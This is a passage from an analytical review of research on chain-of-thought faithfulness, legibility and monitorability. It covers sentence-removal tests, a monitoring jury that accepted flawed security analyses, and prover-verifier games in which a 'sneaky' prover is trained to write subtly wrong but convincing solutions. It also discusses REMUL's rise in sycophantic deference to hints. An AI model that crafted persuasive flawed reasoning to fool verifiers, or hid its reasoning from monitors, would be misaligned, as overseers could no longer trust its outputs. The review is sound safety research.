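### Removing one sentence at a time

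Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 larger and mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini. They used six tasks, ranging from judging whether a review is positive to answering medical exam questions. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked the model for the answer again. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model is given only that sentence and the question. The overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). A trace with six sentences, of which two are necessary and one is sufficient, scores 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

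Most of the general-purpose models had low necessity. On reviews, it was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 and 15% for Claude Opus, compared with 88% for o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, not size, makes models faithful. MiniMax-M2.5's necessity on reviews was 37% and Qwen3.5-122B's was 0%, though both use 10 billion parameters per token.

Their data also appear to support a trade-off with accuracy. They list accuracy and necessity for 17 model-task pairs outside reviews and school mathematics, and the correlation between the two is about −0.71. Claude Opus got 93% of the medical questions right with a necessity of 2%, while Nemotron-Ultra got 26% right with a necessity of 73%. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 are exceptions, with about 80% accuracy and more than 80% necessity on sorting news stories by topic.

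Some of these numbers probably come from misreading the models' replies. Basu and Chakraborty report that an early version of their answer-reading program gave Claude Opus 27% accuracy and 73% necessity on the news task. After they corrected the program, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final figures on the same task, 36% and 76%, are close to Claude's before the correction, although the researchers say Gemini did reach wrong conclusions.

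The result for o4-mini is even harder to accept. Its sufficiency on reviews was 1.6%, meaning that when it saw the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it almost never repeated its original answer. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would match half the time. The most plausible explanation is that many of its replies contained no answer that the program could read. If so, its high necessity is also an artefact, because a missing answer would count as a changed one.

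The case for reinforcement learning has other weaknesses. The two DeepSeek-R1 models are distilled versions that learned by imitating the larger R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Grok-4's reasoning mode scored low, and Basu and Chakraborty classify it as not trained with reinforcement learning. They note that its developer hasn't disclosed the training method, and they base the classification on how the model behaved, which makes the comparison circular. They also cite RFEval, a 2026 benchmark by Han and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

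A test that removes one sentence at a time can also miss real dependence on the trace. Writing out its reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on school mathematics by 55 percentage points, but removing a sentence changed its answer only about 4% of the time. This can happen because traces repeat information. If one sentence gives the total for three boxes of 12 pencils as 36 and the next is "so she has 36 pencils", the model can still answer 36 after either sentence is removed.

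Basu and Chakraborty reply that repetition can't explain very low scores. They argue that if a trace contains *k* independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 routes or more. But their bound implies *at most* 1,000 routes, and two complete routes would be enough to reduce necessity to zero.

Xin seems to disagree with Basu and Chakraborty about both size and training. Xin found that dependence rises with capability, and that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters scored within 3 percentage points of each other before and after post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant). But the tests differ in how easily a model can recover from the change. Xin's edit makes the latest arrangement in the trace wrong, and a model can avoid the error only by redoing every swap from the start. Basu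 and Chakraborty's test deletes a sentence, which leaves the model with the question and every other sentence. A model could therefore follow every edit in Xin's box task and ignore every deletion in the other test without changing how it uses its trace.

In disclosure tests, according to Xin's summary, Young found that training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model would acknowledge a hint. Xin also cites Hase and Potts (2026), who found that larger models are no more faithful than small ones before any special training.

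### Do the metrics measure the same thing?

If these scores all measured one property, training a model to improve one should improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, one set of science questions and one set of logic questions.

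The researchers compared two kinds of metric. *Contextual* metrics change the text, as early answering and adding mistakes do. A *parametric* metric changes the model itself, by making it unlearn the content of one reasoning step and checking whether its answer changes. For each question, the researchers sampled several traces and scored them with one metric. They then either finetuned the model on the best trace or used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer the best trace to the worst. Finally, they measured the trained model on the other metrics.

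Training on a contextual metric improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the parametric metric improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric metric as the more reliable target, but its advantage in consistency is small.

Gains carried over less well among four contextual metrics that damage or reword the trace. Training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases, or 67%, when chance would give about half. Training Llama 3.1-8B on the adding-mistakes score roughly doubled that score, from 0.097 to 0.191, but its early-answering score fell slightly, from 0.121 to 0.119. Training on adding mistakes also made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This conflict makes sense because a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the trace is reworded, and on adding mistakes by changing its answer when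 the trace is damaged. Training a model to react to every edit could easily lower its paraphrasing score.

Accuracy on the science questions rose in every configuration, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with finetuning and 6.3 with DPO. On the logic questions, it rose in 17 of 30 configurations and barely changed on average. Practice on similar questions may account for some of the gain, since Sun and colleagues compare the trained models with untrained ones. Still, these models became more faithful by several measures without a general loss of accuracy, a result one would not expect from the negative correlations across existing models.

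Agreement between metrics still wouldn't prove that any of them is valid. Two scores can rise together because both depend on the same irrelevant feature, such as how confident the model is in its answer. Sun and colleagues say that they measure agreement and do not claim to verify the metrics.

### When monitorability falls

Reports about monitorability should be read with the same care. According to Xin's summary of MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, more capable models tend to be less monitorable, though this tendency is weaker when the factors that decide the answer also shape the intermediate steps. OpenAI's safety overview of September 2026 likewise reports a decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. Such a decrease could mean that a model's traces leave more out, that the monitor's task is harder, or that training changed in some way unrelated to capability.

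*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a monitor that failed despite having all the relevant information. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Its judgement matched the human label in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across this model and two larger ones, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

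In one case, the model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory to copy it. This sounds reasonable but is wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis, but a human expert with the same materials rejected it. Across the whole set, the expert agreed with the original human labels much more often than the jury did.

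Li and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis reflected the model's internal computation. Removing an internal signal linked to identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing randomly chosen signals changed it in 5 to 11. This result is borderline (*p* = 0.051), so the example is stronger evidence that the jury was poor than that the traces were faithful.

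In their other example, they told the same DeepSeek model that an expert favoured a wrong option, and GPT-5.4 had to detect when this had changed the answer. It was right in all 22 cases, but it may not have needed the trace. Every changed answer was the expert's wrong option and every unchanged one was correct, so checking only the final answer would also have given the right result in all 22 cases. Most of the traces mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the hint took effect all failed, so it remains unknown whether those mentions describe how the hint worked.

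## Experiments that train for readable or checkable reasoning

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained the same model in two ways on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained one version only to reach the right answer, and the other to reach it with a solution that a much smaller model could check. People found the second version's solutions easier to judge, but it solved fewer problems. The researchers call this loss of accuracy, compared with training for correctness alone, a *legibility tax*.

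### The prover–verifier game

The *prover* is the model that writes the solutions. The *verifier*, a smaller model, reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Both belong to the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. Both roles aim for a high score, the *helpful* prover with a correct solution and the *sneaky* prover with a wrong one. The sneaky prover is instructed to introduce a subtle flaw and not point it out. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier could learn to approve any solution written in a tidy, confident style, and the helpful prover would only need to copy that style.

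Kirchner and colleagues want two conditions to hold. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of these solutions. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model of the prover's kind could write. The researchers analyse an idealised game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers then respond as well as they can. They prove that this game has a stable outcome, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, exactly when both conditions hold. But the proof lets a prover be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training may not find a stable outcome, so the experiment aims only for an approximation.

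Training runs in rounds. The verifier first trains on pairs of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, learning to give the correct one a higher score. The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. In the next round, both models restart from their original weights, but the verifier's training data now include solutions from the earlier provers, so it can learn from wrong solutions that the previous verifier scored too highly.

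The reward combines the verifier's score with the correctness of the answer. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the method subtracts the batch's average score from each score. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average earns its adjusted score if it fits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with an average score of 1:

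| Solution by the helpful prover | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A wrong but fairly convincing solution gets a higher reward than a correct but unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this because putting convincingness first made the training work better in practice.

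### What happened to the solutions

Training for correctness alone made the prover much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible.

The researchers measured the effect on readers by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. The contractors judged solutions from the original prover reliably. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the correctness-only model, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve consistently.

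Checkability training had the opposite effect. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was considerably more accurate than the original prover and its solutions were just as legible, but it was still much less accurate than the correctness-only model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%.

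The human test may exaggerate the harm from correctness-only training. A longer solution is harder to judge in 45 seconds even if every step is clear. The researchers also left out problems on which all of a prover's solutions were correct or all were wrong. A more accurate prover gets the easy problems right every time, so the problems that remain are probably harder to judge. This exclusion can't explain why judgements improved during checkability training, because that prover also became more accurate.

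Meanwhile the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution is well organised but has one false step, which gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. So the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. The contractors caught fewer flaws in later rounds, but this was a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

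The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size, but became unstable with one ten times smaller than that range. One solution from the unstable run, to a question about a father's age, begins with several sentences about defining "useful concepts" and ends with a total of 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people found the solutions hard to judge, although the human figures here come from the same pilot. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either result. If the result for the large verifier holds, a solution that a model as strong as the prover accepts may still be hard for a person to follow.

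### Where the 20 points may have gone

The correctness-only model and the helpful prover differed in more than legibility, so the gap between them doesn't isolate its cost.

The reward is an obvious possible cause of the legibility tax, because the helpful prover lost points for a correct solution that the verifier found unconvincing. Correctness-only training never penalises a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first. The helpful prover received the verifier's score for any correct solution and −2, lower than almost any verifier score, for any wrong one. This could have shown whether a different reward lowers the tax, but the two provers quickly adopted different styles, and a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking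 the mathematics, and they didn't run the human test on these solutions.

The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single network, with the same weights but different instructions. Half of the network's training went into writing wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suggest that sharing weights may have been one reason. They later trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifier, but they didn't train a separate helpful prover, so it is unknown how much sharing weights reduced accuracy.

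Early stopping could have added to the gap. In the main run, each round ended once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next round started again from the original weights, so the helpful prover never had one long, uninterrupted run. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds that didn't, which makes early stopping a less likely cause. They also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only run at a less accurate but more legible stage, so the size of the gap depends partly on that choice.

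The prover had no hidden scratchpad. It had to solve the problem in the same text that the verifier judged, so a false start or a second attempt could lower its score. The model trained only for correctness freely included extra attempts, solving problems in several ways. Kirchner and colleagues therefore say that their measure of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic". They suggest training one model to solve problems as accurately as possible and a second to turn its reasoning into a readable proof.

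### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee, at KAIST, built such a pair. Their *solver* is a small, older model, Llama-2-7b-chat, trained only to reach right answers. Their *translator* starts from the same base model. It reads the problem and the solver's work, then rewrites the solution for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The game is similar to the original, but a *faithful translator* replaces the helpful prover and has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. A sneaky translator still argues for a wrong answer.

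These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver's and translator's scores differ by one problem. The design makes this result almost inevitable, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. The experiment doesn't establish whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did no human test. They judge from samples that the translations became shorter and better structured.

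One of their samples casts doubt on this. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds it still calculated 126, but then wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round contains the same two steps and ends with 126. The only important difference between the two solutions is the last line, so a reader has to do the missing addition to know which is right.

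The 22.3% is also a poor guide to the size of the tax. Kim and Lee reproduced the ordinary game with much weaker models, a different learning algorithm, a different loss for the verifier and new prompts, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They ended training at round four because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. The 35-point gap between this model and the solver therefore isn't a second measurement of the gap that Kirchner and colleagues found.

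It also does not identify the cause of the tax, because the new design both separates the goals of correctness and checkability and gives the system a place to reason before it writes the proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of earlier reasoning could be another main cause. Telling these explanations apart would require training a single prover in the ordinary game and letting it reason privately before it writes its proof. If that prover matched the solver's accuracy, private reasoning alone would be enough to remove the tax.

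Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker condition than requiring the translation to reflect what determined the answer. Suppose the prompt for the library problem had included the hint "I think it's 168", and the solver had copied it. A translator could write out the multiplication and the addition, reach 168, and count as faithful, even though the solver had used neither calculation to get its answer. The translator is prompted to use the same reasoning as the solver, but its reward depends only on the final answer.

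This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether 168 is correct, but finding out why the model answered 168 still requires reading the solver's trace, which is no clearer than before. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they define legibility as being able to verify a solution regardless of how the model reached it. They also warn that training a trace to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions, and leaving the trace alone avoids that risk.

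When the solver's answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the faithful translator has to write an argument for that answer. In those cases, Kim and Lee's proof treats the faithful translator, like the sneaky one, as a player whose role is to trick the verifier. Their practical reward subtracts points if the translation of a wrong solution scores above average, but not enough to change the incentive. They standardise the scores in groups of four, so an adjusted score can't exceed about 1.7, and a convincing translation of a wrong solution loses at most that much. An unconvincing one loses 2, so the translator gets a higher reward for making the wrong solution at least fairly convincing.

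### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

A developer can also reward a simple feature of readable text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and a fixed output format. It became very good at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the researchers added a *language-consistency reward*:

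reward = (words in the target language) ÷ (all words in the trace).

They add this number to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, then, ignoring the format reward, a correct output earns 1.75 when three quarters of its trace is in English and 2 when all of it is. A wrong answer with an all-English trace earns 1. With these weights, a wrong answer can never beat a correct one on language alone, whereas in the prover–verifier game a convincing wrong solution could beat an unconvincing correct one.

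The reported loss in performance is correspondingly small. Guo and colleagues found a "slight degradation" but kept the reward because people prefer readable traces. They tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which did about as well in mathematics with the reward as without it, and slightly worse in coding.

The accuracy loss might be larger in other languages. DeepSeek's base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and Guo and colleagues suggest that it may reason better in those two. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) notes that Guo and colleagues didn't measure how far R1's language drifted, or in which direction. In its own experiments with GRPO, traces reverted to the dominant pretraining language as training went on. If models drift this way because they reason better in that language, rewarding them for staying in a less familiar one would reduce accuracy more.

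DeepSeek's scores at different stages of development seem to suggest a much larger cost:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after finetuning on readable traces | R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
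| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Readability didn't cause the 19-point drop on AIME. R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model in the next column started from the same base model and had learned only from a few thousand readable, conversational traces. Guo and colleagues attribute its lower scores to the small size of that dataset. This model then gained 15 points on AIME while the language reward was in use. The final R1 beats R1-Zero on AIME and programming and trails it on the other two benchmarks, but by then the models differed in too many ways to attribute these results to the language reward.

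The small controlled test is better evidence, but it concerns a very limited kind of legibility, since a trace can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

### Learning from traces that people find clear

Finetuning raises a related question: do models learn more from traces that people can understand? Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, finetuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about which events happened at the same time. Each question comes with a list of facts, and usually one or two of them are enough to answer it. The researchers compared four kinds of training trace:

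- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, from questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of R1's answers, also by GPT-4o-mini
- short, correct traces from a program that picks out the relevant facts

Three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B, were most accurate after training on R1's own traces. The program's correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones were among the least useful.

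People ranked the traces very differently. Bhambri and colleagues showed each kind to 25 participants, who rated five examples on five-point scales. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 for qualities such as being easy to follow, while the program's traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Participants also rated R1's traces as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for users, much as Kim and Lee do.

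The mismatch is real, but it doesn't show that clarity caused the lower accuracy, because the traces differed in length and content as well as style. R1's traces contain comparisons and checks that a 100-word summary has to leave out, and the program's traces do little more than point to the right facts. If a model uses its trace as working memory, it may learn more from a trace that includes more of the work. A cleaner experiment would compare two copies of the model, one finetuned on clearly written steps and the other on a muddled version of the same steps. The study also covers only one set of questions and fairly small models.

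### When checking the steps raises accuracy

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an earlier OpenAI experiment, found the reverse of a legibility tax. It compared two ways of training a model to score solutions to mathematics problems. *Outcome supervision* trains the scoring model only on whether a solution reached the right answer, while *process supervision* trains it on whether each step is sound.

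For process supervision, people labelled about 800,000 steps. They marked a step as negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and the instructions also required any calculation in it to be easy to verify. The labels therefore reward checkable steps as well as correct ones. The scoring model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. One doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. A solution with three steps at 0.9 scores 0.73, while one with steps at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5 scores only 0.49.

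For each test problem, another model wrote many solutions, and Lightman and colleagues took the one that the scoring model rated highest. With process supervision, this gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult benchmark, and outcome supervision did worse. On recent science and mathematics exams, which the models couldn't have seen in pretraining, process supervision scored 72.9% and outcome supervision 63.8%. The two scoring models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical sets, and process supervision again did better. They call this a *negative alignment tax*, meaning that the safer method also performs better.

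Lightman and colleagues' result is consistent with the prover–verifier result because their experiment didn't train any model to write more clearly. A scoring model chose the most checkable solutions written by a fixed model, so that model's ability to solve problems didn't change. Checkability training does change the model that writes the solutions, and can make it worse at solving problems. Lightman and colleagues left reinforcement learning on that model for later work, so their result doesn't show whether training on step scores would make a model more accurate than training on answers alone.

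The step labels also serve the same goal as the final answer. Most wrong solutions to hard problems go wrong partway through, and a label on the exact step gives the scoring model much more to learn from than a single label for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains the gain. In the prover–verifier game, by contrast, the researchers already knew the right answers, and the verifier's score added a separate requirement that a correct solution could fail to meet. Process supervision also benefited from human labels, which supplied information that automatic answer-checking doesn't contain.

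The gain may also depend on difficulty and scale. Lightman and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, who used grade-school problems, as Kirchner and colleagues later did. In that 2022 study, process and outcome supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers, though process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues think the study had too few step labels for process supervision's advantage to appear.

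## Experiments that reward faithful reasoning

In the prover–verifier game, a verifier scores a finished solution. Sivakumaran and colleagues' method, REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners), instead gives other models the beginning of a trace to finish. The model in training, called the *speaker*, earns a reward when these *listeners* reach the same answer as it did.

### The matching reward

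The speaker writes a trace and an answer. The method then cuts the trace after 25, 50 and 75% of its lines. Three listeners (Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B) each receive the question and the three shortened traces, but not the speaker's answer, and continue each trace to an answer. The *matching reward* is the number of these nine answers that equal the speaker's.

Suppose the speaker answers C. One listener reaches C from the first quarter of the trace, two reach it from the first half, and all three reach it from the first three quarters. The reward is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, even if C is wrong.

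GRPO compares this reward with those of four other outputs for the same question and updates all the speaker's weights. With five outputs per question and nine continuations per output, one pass through the 1,250 training questions takes 56,250 continuations. Only the speaker is needed after training, so the listeners add no computation at that stage.

The questions come from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the predecessor of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, including puzzles about the order of objects. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two speakers, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and tested them on four other sets of multiple-choice questions:

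- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), 120 questions
- ZebraLogicBench, 3,259 questions about logic-grid puzzles
- MuSR, 250 murder mysteries
- FOLIO, 202 questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises

The researchers call a trace faithful if a similarly capable listener can carry it out and reach the same conclusion. This definition is closer to legibility than to the usual sense of faithfulness, since a listener can follow an argument that played no part in producing the speaker's answer. Listeners also see the question and may solve it without the trace. GRPO removes part of this effect by comparing only outputs for the same question, but an output still scores higher if its answer is the one listeners would have given anyway.

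The reward also discourages late corrections. Suppose a trace works towards B for 80% of its length, then finds a mistake and ends on C. The listeners aren't shown the correction, so they answer B unless they find the mistake themselves, and the speaker gets a low reward. If the speaker had missed the mistake and answered B, it could have received all nine points. This may be one reason accuracy fell. After the full REMUL procedure, Qwen3's traces contained fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on". The average fell from 4.37 to 3.70 on BBEH and from 3.79 to 3.18 on FOLIO. It isn't known how many of the missing reversals would have led to a right answer.

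### Training for one goal at a time

Sivakumaran and colleagues compared several ways of changing the same models. These are the changes for Qwen3-14B relative to the untrained model, averaged over the four test sets:

| Method | Accuracy (points) | Hint usage (points) | Early-answering AOC | Adding-mistakes AOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | +0.054 | +0.042 |
| Correctness reward only | +2.8 | −2.3 | −0.040 | −0.018 |
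| Both rewards added together | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Reward for hint usage | −4.9 | +12.6 | −0.040 | −0.026 |
| Steering | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.028 | +0.016 |

The matching reward and the correctness reward had opposite effects on every measure. Phi-4 showed the same pattern. The matching reward raised its hint usage by 3.7 points and lowered its accuracy by 2.2, while the correctness reward lowered its hint usage by 1.4 points and raised its accuracy by about 3.

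The best evidence for the accuracy cost is Qwen3's result on ZebraLogicBench, where accuracy fell from 32.6% to 28.9%. With 3,259 questions, that is more than three standard errors. The corresponding drop on BBEH is three or four questions, and Phi-4's accuracy on FOLIO rose slightly. The figures also seem to come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

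Directly rewarding hint usage raised it far more than the matching reward did, but both AOC scores fell. The model learned to mention hints without depending more on its trace, as one would expect if disclosure and dependence are separate properties. Accuracy fell more than in any other run.

The steering method, MAT-Steer, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed pattern to its internal activity in one layer. The pattern comes from contrasting examples, such as outputs that mention a hint and outputs that don't. MAT-Steer was the only method in the table that improved all four averages, although the gains were small. On Phi-4, accuracy and hint usage each rose by about half a point or less.

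The AOC gains may partly reflect lost accuracy, because Sivakumaran and colleagues say that their curves plot accuracy. If so, a model that loses 3.2 points of accuracy at every cut gains 0.032 in AOC without changing how it uses its trace, which would be more than half of the early-answering gain. Two results count against this explanation. The model trained on hint usage lost even more accuracy, but its AOC fell. The full REMUL procedure, whose masked finetuning step restores accuracy, still left both AOC scores about 0.03 above those of the untrained model. The gain is therefore probably real, but it did not appear on MuSR, where early-answering AOC was 0.332 before training with the matching reward and 0.330 after it.

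Legibility moved in the same direction. On the autorater's percentage scale, it rose by 1.5 points with the matching reward and fell by 2.1 with the correctness reward. These are tiny changes, equal to 0.06 and 0.08 points on the original scale of 0 to 4.

### Why the combined reward failed

The obvious way to get both accuracy and faithfulness is to reward both in the same run. Sivakumaran and colleagues tried

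combined reward = matches + 3 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0),

where 3 is the number of listeners. Qwen3 ended up less accurate than before training and mentioned hints less often. The training curves show that each reward rose when the researchers trained on it alone. With the two together, the matching part rose more slowly than before and the correctness part stagnated. The researchers conclude that the two goals conflict and largely cancel each other out.

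The weights offer another explanation. As the formula is written, matches are worth up to 9 points and a right answer only 3, so a wrong answer with nine matches earns 9, while a right answer with four earns 7. A group of five outputs shows what GRPO would do with such rewards:

| Answer | Matches | Reward if correctness is worth 3 | Advantage | Reward if correctness is worth 9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
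| Right | 4 | 7 | 0 | 13 | +1.25 |
| Right | 3 | 6 | −0.71 | 12 | +0.91 |
| Wrong | 9 | 9 | +1.41 | 9 | −0.14 |
| Wrong | 8 | 8 | +0.71 | 8 | −0.49 |
| Wrong | 5 | 5 | −1.41 | 5 | −1.53 |

With the published weight, training on this group makes two of the wrong outputs more likely, but neither of the right ones. If correctness were worth 9, training would make both right outputs more likely. A reward dominated by matches would also explain why the matching part of the reward kept rising while the correctness part stayed flat.

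But the weighting can't fully explain the failure. If matches had dominated the reward, hint usage and AOC should have risen as they did with the matching reward alone, and they didn't. The researchers also say they rewarded the two goals equally, which would be true if their program averaged the matches over the three cuts instead of adding them up. In that case correctness already had the larger weight used in the right-hand columns, and the failure would be better evidence that the goals conflict. The researchers report only one weight, so it is too early to say that a single reinforcement-learning run can't improve both goals. Several runs with different weights would show whether some balance can.

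### How strong is the hint evidence?

The headline claim that REMUL makes models more faithful is based on hint usage, where the gains are small compared with the uncertainty. On BBEH, untrained Qwen3 mentioned the hint in 34 of 60 changed answers, and the full REMUL version did so in 35 of 59. The gain of 2.6 points comes from one more mention and one fewer changed answer. With the matching reward alone, the count was 34 of 55. The number of mentions stayed the same, and the score rose because five fewer answers changed without a mention of the hint.

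ZebraLogicBench has many more changed answers. There the full method raised hint usage from 67.3% of 1,247 changed answers to 70.1% of 1,261. This gain of 2.8 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily have arisen by chance. It is more persuasive that hint usage rose on all four test sets for both models, but the four results for each model come from the same training run and can't count as four independent confirmations.

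The same uncertainty affects the claim that the listeners should be different models. When three copies of Qwen3 replaced the mixed group, hint usage was 2.0 points lower on BBEH (about one answer) and 2.1 points lower on ZebraLogicBench. The case for having several listeners is stronger, because accuracy on ZebraLogicBench was 3.7 points lower with a single randomly chosen listener than with three.

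It is also unclear which hints the models saw. The printed prompt inserts the correct answer into the sentence "I think the answer is …", yet 100 of 202 answers on FOLIO changed after the hint. Qwen3 got 75.3% of these questions right without a hint, so only about 50 of its original answers were wrong. At least 50 of the changes must therefore have been from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the prompt supposedly gave the right one. Random variation could explain some of these changes, because the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. Asking each question twice without a hint would have shown how many answers change by chance.

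Sivakumaran and colleagues also report how often Qwen3 changed its answer to match the hint. If every hint was correct, the model could switch to the hinted answer only when its first answer was wrong. Given that limit and the number of changed answers on each test set, the average rate could be at most about 37%, but they report 38.6% for the untrained model. Either some hints named a wrong option or the figures come from different runs.

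After the full REMUL procedure, the rate was 41.8%. The researchers acknowledge this slight increase in sycophancy, the tendency to defer to the user, and note that deference can raise hint usage. This may be because a model that has switched to the user's option has more reason to mention the hint than one whose answer changed at random. The average share of answers that changed was 48.8% both before and after training, but the portion of those changes that went to the hinted option rose from about 79% to 86%. If models mentioned the hint 40 percentage points more often after switching to that option than after other changes, this shift would add about 2.6 points to hint usage, as much as the whole average gain for Qwen3.

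The phrase search makes this worse, because it counts phrases such as "You are right" that a more deferential model is likely to write. Having a judge read the whole trace would be a better test. Until someone does that, the rise in AOC is stronger evidence for REMUL than the rise in hint usage.

### Learning from the most faithful traces

An earlier set of experiments had less success. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored individual traces by early answering, using the probability of the final answer after each step. They then tried three ways to make models write more traces like the high-scoring ones.

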